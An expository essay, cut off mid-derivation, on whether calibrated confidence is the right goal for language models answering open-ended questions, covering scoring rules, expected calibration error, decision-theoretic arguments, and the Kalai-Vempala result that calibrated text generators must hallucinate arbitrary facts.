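# Is calibration the right goal for language models that answer open-ended questions?

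## What calibration means for a model that answers in free text

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. The usual example, which the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1982, is a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of her whole record, not of any single forecast. It also doesn't require her forecasts to be informative. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is perfectly calibrated. Her forecasts would not help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

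Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce probabilities too. The forecaster's test applies directly to a multiple-choice exam, because the model gives each option a probability and one option is right. But most chatbot users type a question and get sentences back.

### Open-ended questions

A question is open-ended when the model has to write an answer instead of picking one from a list. There is then no limit to the possible answers, and two answers in very different words can be equally right. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard tools for evaluating calibration break down for these reasons. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" are different texts that give the same answer. Scoring them requires a judgment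 that they match, which in practice often comes from a second language model.

Some questions, such as a request to name a member of a band, also have several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a test set of 12,000 question-answer pairs, in which each question has one, two, four or six correct answers. A three-paragraph reply can contain dozens of claims, some true, some false and some too vague to grade, so a single mark of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't fit the whole reply. Much of the evidence on calibration therefore comes from short factual questions, where a reply makes one claim and a grader can check it.

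### Probabilities of tokens and of whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

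Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

That 0.36 is the probability of one exact wording, which is different from the chance that the answer is right. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to get tiny probabilities even when they are correct (some researchers take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths). An answer's probability is also split among its possible phrasings. If a model always gives the same answer but spreads it evenly over ten phrasings, each phrasing has probability 0.1.

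### Two things called calibration

Researchers use the one word for two properties, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

**Calibration of generated text** compares a model's output with the source of its training data. Pieces of information that the model produces with equal probability form a group, and the model is calibrated in this sense if each group has the same total probability under the model as in the source. In Kalai and Vempala's notation, $g(y)$ is the probability that the model produces the piece of information $y$, $p(y)$ is the probability of $y$ in the source, and $B_z$ is the set of all $y$ with $g(y) = z$. The model is calibrated if $p(B_z) = g(B_z)$ for every $z$.

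Suppose a model produces one of four statements about what someone ate for lunch, the first with probability 0.4 and the other three with probability 0.2 each. In the source, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model's probabilities for the second and fourth statements are wrong, but the three statements it gives the same probability total 0.6 in both the model and the source, so the model is calibrated. If the first statement had probability 0.5 in the source, the totals would differ by 0.1 for both the first statement and the group of three, and Kalai and Vempala's measure of miscalibration would be 0.1.

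They define calibration over pieces of information because calibration over single tokens means little. Trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but write mostly gibberish.

Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that an answer is correct. **Calibration of confidence** means that, among the answers a model gives with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct. For example, of 200 answers given with confidence 0.7, 140 should be correct.

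A model can meet either definition without meeting the other, because the first doesn't involve truth and the second doesn't involve training data. A model that faithfully reproduces the statistics of its source text may still say it is "95% sure" of every answer when a user asks. A model trained to decline obscure questions may differ greatly from its source text and still attach accurate percentages to the answers it does give. Writers who say only "calibration" usually mean calibration of confidence.

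### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted chatbots of the time to give each answer with either a probability or a phrase on a scale from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. The stated confidences were typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to the text of their answers, often cutting calibration error by about half.

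However, the result depends on how one asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave five small open models the same questions in three formats, which asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, confidence as one of five labels, or a choice between answering and passing. The strongest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25, below the threshold of 0.60 set in advance. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies stated 90 or higher, yet in about 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so at least one of the two responses cannot reflect a 90% chance. The models had between 0.5 and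 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across formats.

Agreement among repeated answers is a second source of confidence estimates. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence. If eight answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.8. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no self-report, but agreement is only a stand-in for correctness. Wang and colleagues note that a model's answers can all agree and all be wrong. Confidence can also be too low when a question has several right answers. In an example from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, variation among correct answers alone lowers it to 0.3.

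A third method uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a question. Researchers record these states for questions whose answers they can grade, then fit a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer will be correct. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), such a probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence on four sets of factual questions, for two families of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot use this method on a commercial model if the company keeps its internals private.

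A probe also learns to predict whatever its trainers label. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would agree, not whether they were correct. The probe's predictions matched the measured agreement moderately well in most cases, while stated confidence was almost unrelated to either (a rank correlation of 0.09). A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these measures the tester used.

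### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

If each answer has a confidence figure and a grade, we can draw a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows confidence, divided into intervals called bins, and the vertical axis shows the share of answers in each bin that were correct. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

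*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) contains a typical calibration plot for a model that forecasts real events. Below 0.5, the model's stated probabilities were close to how often its answers were right. Above 0.5, it was overconfident. Answers stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and those stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

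$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the number of answers in all, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
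| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.05. For the forecasting model above it was 0.093 with stated probabilities and 0.044 with a probe.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 30 of the second 50 answers in the table were correct, that row would have a gap of 0.1 in the other direction, and the ECE would rise to 0.1. But if all 100 of those answers were in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.7, and the ECE would be 0. Binning had a smaller effect in an example with real data. For one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues computed an ECE of 0.050 for their probe with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. Small differences in ECE between two models deserve little weight if the binning differs, and only somewhat more if it is the same.

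### Scores that reward honest probabilities

ECE has another weakness as a target. In the table, 65 of the 100 answers are correct, so a model that attached 0.65 to every one of them would bring its ECE to zero while giving no hint of which answers to doubt. Proper scoring rules are harder to satisfy in this way. A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities that a forecaster optimises, in expectation, by reporting what she believes. The two best-known examples apply to a single answer with confidence $c$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both:

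$$\text{Brier score} = (c - y)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -\bigl[\,y \ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and wonders what to report. Her expected Brier score is

$$0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2 = (c - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The first term is zero only at $c = 0.7$. Her expected score is 0.25 whether she reports 0.9 to sound authoritative or retreats to 0.5. The expected logarithmic score, $-0.7\ln c - 0.3\ln(1-c)$, is also lowest at 0.7, where it is about 0.61. It is about 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

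Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $c$ and $y$, her expected penalty would be $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest when she reports $c = 1$.

On the 100 answers in the table, the average Brier score is 0.21, while a constant confidence of 0.65 would score 0.2275. The model with the worse ECE therefore has the better Brier score, because its two levels of confidence partly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

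The logarithmic score is also central to how developers build language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they adjust the model to minimize the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training texts $x$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). This is a proper score for texts, so it rewards a model for matching their source, whether or not the source's statements are true. Later stages, known together as post-training, use other objectives to turn the result into an assistant.

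### Abstention and hallucination

A model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Asking for more context can serve the same purpose. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None abstained, and all three gave wrong answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

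Such output is commonly called hallucination, but authors define the term differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it broadly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident errors, meaning those delivered without appropriate qualification.

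Suppose a chatbot gives someone's birthday as 3 July, and the true date is in autumn. That is a hallucination in both the broad and the narrow sense. If the chatbot instead says "Possibly in July, though I'm unsure", the answer is still a hallucination in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it is only an error. The choice of definition affects what a developer can hope to achieve, because a model can stop hallucinating in the narrow sense by wording its guesses differently, without getting any more facts right.

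### The question and four views

A model stores what it has learned in a fixed number of parameters, and people can ask about more facts than those parameters hold, so some of its answers will be guesses. Should calibrated confidence be the main statistical goal for such a model when it answers in free text?

- One view is that it should, because users and other software need to know how far to trust an answer, and that every evaluation ought to report it.
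- A second view holds that calibration is worth little unless confidence also separates correct answers from wrong ones.
- On a third, the goal should follow from the cost of an error, which fixes how likely an answer must be to be correct before giving it beats abstaining.
- The fourth asks that the doubt a model expresses in words match the doubt that shows in how much its own answers vary.

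## The case for calibration as the main target

People who want calibrated confidence to be the main goal for language models argue that anyone can act on it as it stands, anyone can check it against results, and ordinary training tends to produce it. Researchers who study language models' confidence already largely work towards this goal. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that calibration is not enough, but still describes it as the primary criterion in that literature. Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard academic questions, which reports calibration error as a central result.

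### Acting on a stated confidence

Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot can use it or ignore it. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to her if she uses it, let an error cost her $L$, and let ignoring the answer be worth 0. If the answer comes with calibrated confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ of all answers with that figure are correct, so using them earns her on average

$$c \cdot 1 - (1-c)L = (1+L)\,c - L$$

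This is positive exactly when

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The ratio on the right is the correctness threshold. An answer is worth using if its probability of being correct is above this threshold. The threshold is 0.5 if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, 0.75 if $L = 3$, and 0.9 if $L = 9$.

No other policy based on $c$ alone does better than the threshold policy. Such a policy can only choose what share of the answers at each confidence level to use. Each answer she uses earns $(1+L)c - L$ on average, so her expected total is highest if she uses every answer for which this is positive and none for which it is negative, as the threshold policy does. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, state more generally that among all policies that turn calibrated predictions into actions, acting as if the predictions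 are correct has the best payoff.

Miscalibration can lead a user to make worse decisions about which answers to use. Suppose she gains 1 from using a correct answer and loses $L = 3$ from using a wrong one, so she uses an answer only if its stated confidence is above 0.75. If 100 answers have a stated confidence of 0.8 but only 60 are correct, she uses them all and expects to gain $80 - 3 \times 20 = 20$. She actually gets $60 - 3 \times 40 = -60$, which is worse than the 0 she would get by ignoring them all. Underconfidence also hurts her. If 100 answers have a stated confidence of 0.7 but 90 are correct, she ignores them all and misses a gain of $90 - 3 \times 10 = 60$.

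The same error in confidence can harm one user and not another. If answers stated at 0.95 are right 85% of the time, a user with $L = 3$ still benefits from using them. A user with $L = 9$ would also use them, but would lose a net 50 on every hundred answers. A developer rarely knows how much harm a mistake will do to each reader. A student looking up a quiz answer and a nurse looking up a dose need different thresholds, and calibrated confidence lets each apply their own to the same number. I think this is the best reason to aim for calibration at every level of confidence, not only around one threshold.

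Economists make this point precise with swap regret, which is what a decision maker could have gained, looking back, by replacing one of her actions with another wherever she took it. For example, she might have done better by ignoring every answer she used. According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra observed in 1999 that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no one who trusts them has swap regret, whatever their payoffs. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the rest. If these forecasts are calibrated, someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time, and no swap would improve on that. When forecasts are imperfectly calibrated and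 payoffs lie between 0 and 1, swap regret is at most twice the expected calibration error (ECE), so an ECE of 0.05 limits the average loss from trusting the forecasts to 0.1 per decision.

However, the argument only compares ways of using one set of confidence figures. It doesn't show that a better calibrated model is more useful than a worse calibrated one. Consider again the model that gave 50 answers at 0.9, of which 40 were correct, and 50 at 0.5, of which 25 were correct. With $L = 3$, a user who trusts these figures accepts the first 50 answers and earns $40 - 30 = 10$. If the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would have fallen from 0.05 to 0, but she would have ignored them all and earned nothing.

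### Checking calibration against outcomes

An auditor can test a model's calibration with only a list of its confidence figures and the grades for its answers. She doesn't need the model's parameters or an account of how it reached its answers, so she can run the test even when the company keeps both private. She also doesn't need to know the "true" probability that a given answer is correct, if there is such a thing. Dawid made the same point about rain forecasts in his 1982 paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*.

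That paper also contains a theorem which explains why a bad record should count against a forecaster. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, and then she learns what happened. She is a coherent Bayesian, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability and that she updates them on everything she learns. Someone else selects days for a test, using any rule that relies only on what is known before the day's weather. The rule could pick the days with a forecast near 0.3, or all days that follow a rainy one. Let $p_k$ be the share of selected days up to day $k$ on which it rained, and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for those days. If the number of selected days grows without limit, then

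$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

with probability one according to the forecaster's own beliefs.

The proof treats her errors as winnings in a fair game. Her error on each selected day is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, minus the probability she gave. Given all she knew the day before, she must expect this error to be zero on average, or she would have given a different probability. Dawid divides the error on the $n$-th selected day by $n$ and adds up the results. The variance of this sum stays bounded because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ is finite, so by standard theorems the sum converges and the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

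A coherent forecaster must therefore expect her record to be calibrated. If a long record turns out to be badly calibrated, she has seen a result she considered practically impossible, and we can doubt her forecasts without knowing how she made them.

The theorem doesn't show that she will be calibrated, because the "probability one" is her own belief. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent, but Kadane expects the weather to prove them wrong within days. Dawid saw the result as a problem for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility that she is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence, and if she corrects her forecasts because of a poor record, she becomes incoherent. He thought this dilemma was harmless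 for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users adopt it tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. Language models are systems of this kind, so the dilemma doesn't stop their developers from recalibrating them.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast. A chatbot that answers a thousand factual questions normally isn't told after each answer whether it was right. It is more like a person who estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR in one sitting, a case that Dawid discusses separately. Her errors might all share a cause, and she gets no feedback that would help her notice it.

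Checking calibration on real data also takes care. If no two answers have exactly the same confidence, grouping them by confidence leaves one answer in each group. That answer is either right or wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears far off. Bairaktari and colleagues construct a calibrated forecaster whose apparent decision loss never falls below 1/9, however large the sample. The usual remedy is to round the confidence figures and act on the rounded ones. With a well-chosen number of bins, the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many graded answers. The measure Bairaktari and colleagues propose, which uses soft bins, converges faster. A calibration result also applies only to the kind of questions in the sample. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* stresses that calibration is a property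 of a model's confidence together with a distribution of questions, so good calibration on trivia questions is weak evidence of good calibration on medical ones.

### Why training tends to produce calibration

Calibration would be of little use as a goal if training could not reach it. The argument that it can is based on proper scoring rules, particularly the logarithmic score that developers minimize in pretraining.

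The answers described earlier, with a stated confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6, have an average logarithmic score of $-0.6\ln 0.8 - 0.4\ln 0.2$, or about 0.78. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the score to about 0.67, which is better. The score of any miscalibrated group can be improved this way without new knowledge about the questions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) states this exactly: a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected score. The scoring rule must be strictly proper, meaning that only the honest probability is optimal. Relabelling can't improve a calibrated predictor because it already gives each group its true frequency, which is where a proper score is lowest, and any other predictor improves when each group is relabelled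 with its true frequency.

So a model can become calibrated long before its predictions are as good as they could be. It only has to exhaust one simple type of improvement. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for the Brier score, in which the relabelling may only make gradual corrections. They measure miscalibration with smooth calibration error, an alternative to ECE that doesn't jump when predictions change slightly:

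$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{gain from the best gradual relabelling} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

If the best gradual relabelling would lower the Brier score by only 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

Whether training captures all of these gains depends on the model. Logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve, minimizes the logarithmic score and can still end up badly calibrated. In an example from the paper, the "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a scale, and the "yes" cases between −1 and 3. The right probability is 0.5 everywhere the two groups overlap, but the fitted curve must rise steadily across this region, so some cases that it rates at 0.3 are "yes" half the time. Logistic regression can't change the curve's shape to get the remaining gain. Deep neural networks, which include language models, are much more flexible. A few extra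 layers could compute the relabelling, so one would expect a well-trained network to have learned it already.

Błasiok and colleagues call this last step a heuristic, and they describe one version of it, about the training algorithm itself, as speculative. They also have to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated even though developers had trained them with proper scores. Their explanation is that those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low loss on the training examples did not mean a low loss on new ones. Current models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same.

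Pretraining can make a language model calibrated about facts only to the extent that its source texts are right about them, and post-training may then undo some of that calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the relabelling argument to answers that a model samples repeatedly. It covers only confidence measured by this sampling, tests it on four datasets, and leaves open whether the confidence a model states in words becomes calibrated too.

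Developers can also calibrate a model more directly by grading a separate set of answers and fitting a simple function that turns the model's raw confidence into the probability of being correct, again by minimizing the logarithmic score. This is the standard method of recalibration, and in principle it works on any confidence figure, including one from an overconfident model. I think this makes calibration one of the more attainable goals for a model, provided the graded questions resemble the ones users ask.

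### The proposal to report calibration everywhere

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a position paper by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), is the fullest recent statement of the case. They argue that the methods for measuring calibration are good enough, but that researchers outside the specialty don't use them. They looked at the public reports for nine model releases (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six open models). They found results on dozens of benchmarks in each report, but no calibration results. The earlier GPT-4 report did include some.

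Advocates of calibration want every benchmark result to include a calibration score next to the main score, and every major leaderboard to add a column for it. They want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in method, comparable to leaving out basic training settings. Most benchmarks already grade each answer, so the extra work is mainly recording a confidence figure. They consider this compatible with a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to change how benchmarks score wrong answers and "I don't know". They also want standard prompts and scoring methods for confidence that models state in words, because that is what users see.

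Some of the harms the paper describes fall on users, who adjust their trust to how confident a model sounds. It cites evaluations in which leading models presented invented court decisions and incorrect drug dosages with complete confidence. In software where several models work in sequence, a confidence figure may determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, so an early overconfident error carries through to later steps.

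Miscalibration also harms research. Many teams use one language model to grade another's output, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a miscalibrated grader biases the resulting rankings. Models that generate training data can pass their confident errors on to models trained on that data. Researchers also use confidence to decide which examples to label or discard, and miscalibrated estimates lead them to choose the wrong ones.

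I find the reporting proposal persuasive, mostly because it takes little effort, but parts of the argument for it are weaker. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present no new experiments, and they call their review of nine reports an illustration, not a complete survey. A fabricated court decision does harm partly because it is fabricated, and the paper doesn't separate that harm from the harm due to miscalibration. More importantly, some of the promised benefits require more than calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that, of two models that are right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks correctness is more useful because it flags its errors. But the other model could also be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0.9 confidence for every answer, and it would not flag any errors.

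Their concrete proposals are also limited to tasks with clear grading, such as multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code. For open-ended text, they say that researchers still need to define both confidence and correctness, and that this work should proceed in parallel. The case for calibration in longer answers therefore depends on measures that researchers have not yet agreed on.

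### Calibration without knowledge

The main objection to calibration as a target is that a good calibration record is easy to get without any knowledge, and is therefore uninformative.

The story starts with a negative result. Dawid had wondered whether a coherent forecaster could be certain to end up calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed in a single page that this is impossible. For any such forecaster, he lets the chance of rain depend on her forecast $x$:

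$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

When she says 0.3, the chance is 0.8, and when she says 0.7, the chance is 0.3. No forecast $x$ equals the resulting chance $f(x)$, so she is wrong at every level of confidence. The same kind of example can be built for any forecaster whose method fixes each forecast in advance.

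Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so this alone is not much of a worry. The trouble is that the way around Oakes's result lets a forecaster become calibrated without knowing any meteorology. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the sequence of outcomes. Nature can beat any forecaster who doesn't randomise, in line with Oakes's result, but a forecaster who does can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence. Even an opponent who knows her method can't predict the number she will draw that day, and so can't choose the weather to counter it. She needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

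*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof. The number of days is fixed, and the forecaster chooses each forecast from $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. Her loss is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when she gave it, weighted by the number of those days. Suppose Nature must first announce a strategy, which may be random. Each day the forecaster works out the probability of rain under that strategy and rounds it to the nearest multiple of $1/k$. Over a long period, the frequency of rain on the days with a given forecast will almost certainly be within about $1/k$ of that forecast, so her loss is small.

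In the real game she doesn't see Nature's strategy. But the minimax theorem, which covers games where one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that going second gives no advantage when both players may randomise. So if she can keep her loss small against every announced strategy, there is a single random strategy that keeps her expected loss small against all of them.

It follows that calibration is a poor test of expertise. Foster and Vohra conclude that it cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather from one who knows the exact probabilities. It can even favour the wrong forecaster, as a variant of their example shows, in which dry and rainy days alternate forever:

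| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The forecaster in the last row is the only one who is miscalibrated, yet her forecasts are far more useful than a constant 0.5.

A defender can reply that calibration should hold on many subsets of the record as well as overall. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall but not on even-numbered days. If two dry days are always followed by two rainy ones and the pattern repeats, the forecast passes that check, because rain falls on half of the even-numbered days and half of the odd-numbered ones. But it fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Similarly, a chatbot should be calibrated within each topic or type of question.

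This reply helps in practice, but calibration still doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra report that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check in any countable collection, which can include every check a computer program could carry out. Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that produces a result after finitely many days and reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities. These are worst-case results, and the ignorant forecaster's strategy can require an extreme amount of computation. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if she can factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

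I doubt that language models will game calibration in this elaborate way, since the strategy depends on feedback after every forecast. It is easier to state one's average accuracy every time, and checks on subsets can detect that. The decision argument also holds despite the objection, because it doesn't require the forecaster to be an expert. Someone who trusts an ignorant but calibrated forecaster has no swap regret, though she gets little help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

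Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that tests of expertise should use the Brier score instead. This score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score is low when grouping days by forecast separates rainy days from dry ones. The constant 0.5 forecast in the table has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25, while the forecaster who says 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.01 and 0. Foster and Hart also prove that a simple procedure can remove the calibration part of any forecaster's score as the forecasts come in, without losing the expertise in them. No comparably simple procedure can add expertise to the forecasts of someone who is calibrated but knows nothing.

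## The argument that a calibrated text generator must state falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that a pretrained model that matches the distribution of its training text well will make up certain kinds of facts at a predictable rate, even if every sentence it learned from is true. Their theorem is about the calibration of generated text, but the case for calibration as a goal rests on calibrated confidence. The theorem therefore counts against that case only if calibrated confidence requires calibrated text.

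### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot infer this if its training data never mentioned the lunch. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind the inequality 572 < 120523 from other examples, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

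The setting is generous to the model. Every training document is true, contains at most one arbitrary fact, and comes independently from a source that never changes. There are no misleading prompts, since the model simply produces text. Two further assumptions do the real work. False statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, as they do with lunches: a person eats one on a given day but could have eaten any of thousands. And once the model has read its training data, all the statements it hasn't seen are equally likely to be true. (Kalai and Vempala also prove versions in which this holds only roughly.)

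### Estimating what the training data left out

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact that the training data doesn't contain. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents in it.

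Suppose we have ten posts about lunches. One lunch appears in three posts, another in two, and five more in one post each. The estimate is 5/10, so we should expect about half of future posts to describe a lunch that doesn't appear in these ten posts.

To see why this works, take one post out of the sample and treat it as the new one. Its lunch is new relative to the other nine exactly when it appears only once in the full ten. The share of such posts therefore tells us how often a post would have been a surprise. In symbols, if the source states fact $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the sample has $n$ documents, the expected value of the estimate is

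$$\sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(1-p(y)\bigr)^{n-1}$$

which is exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ documents. The estimate also settles down quickly. With a million documents, it is within 0.008 of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

### The lower bound

Let $h$ be the share of the model's statements that are false, and let $m$ be the Good-Turing estimate. Kalai and Vempala show that, whatever the learning algorithm, with at least 99% probability

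$$h \;\ge\; m \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The miscalibration term is their measure for generated text, except that it now groups statements with similar rather than equal probabilities. The third term is tiny when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The last term accounts for the error of the Good-Turing estimate and shrinks as the training data grows.

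For example, suppose there are a million training documents, half of which each state a fact that appears in no other document, and a million possible falsehoods for each fact. A perfectly calibrated model then has $h \ge 0.5 - 0 - 0.0003 - 0.007$, so at least 49% of its statements of this kind are false.

The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give the unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the source does. Calibration fixes only the total for each group of statements, so a model could shift some of that probability to seen facts by putting both in one group. It can't shift much, because the statements in a group share its probability equally and the unseen ones are far more numerous. The proof then shows that almost all the probability given to unseen statements goes to falsehoods, because nearly all unseen statements are false and the training data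 doesn't show which ones are true.

No general bound could be much higher than this one. Kalai and Vempala show this with a program that outputs a random unseen statement with probability $m$ and a random fact from its training data otherwise. They admit that the program would be a poor language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most a fraction $m$ of its statements are false.

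The bound also has different implications for different kinds of facts. The title of a published article tends to appear in several places, such as its authors' web pages and indexes, so few titles appear only once. The theorem therefore gives no reason for models to invent references, although they notoriously have. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The minutes of a public meeting may contain details that appear nowhere else on the web, and developers increase the share of facts that appear only once when they remove duplicates from training data.

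### From generating statements to classifying them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result, which allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers and covers errors of any kind. They start from the idea that writing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text.

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but invalid ones. The source $p$ produces only valid texts. The model $\hat p$ produces an invalid one with probability $\text{err}$. We can turn this model into a classifier by having it label a text "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, and "invalid" otherwise. To test the classifier, we draw half of the texts from the source and pick the other half evenly from $E$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ be the share that it labels wrongly. Then

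$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

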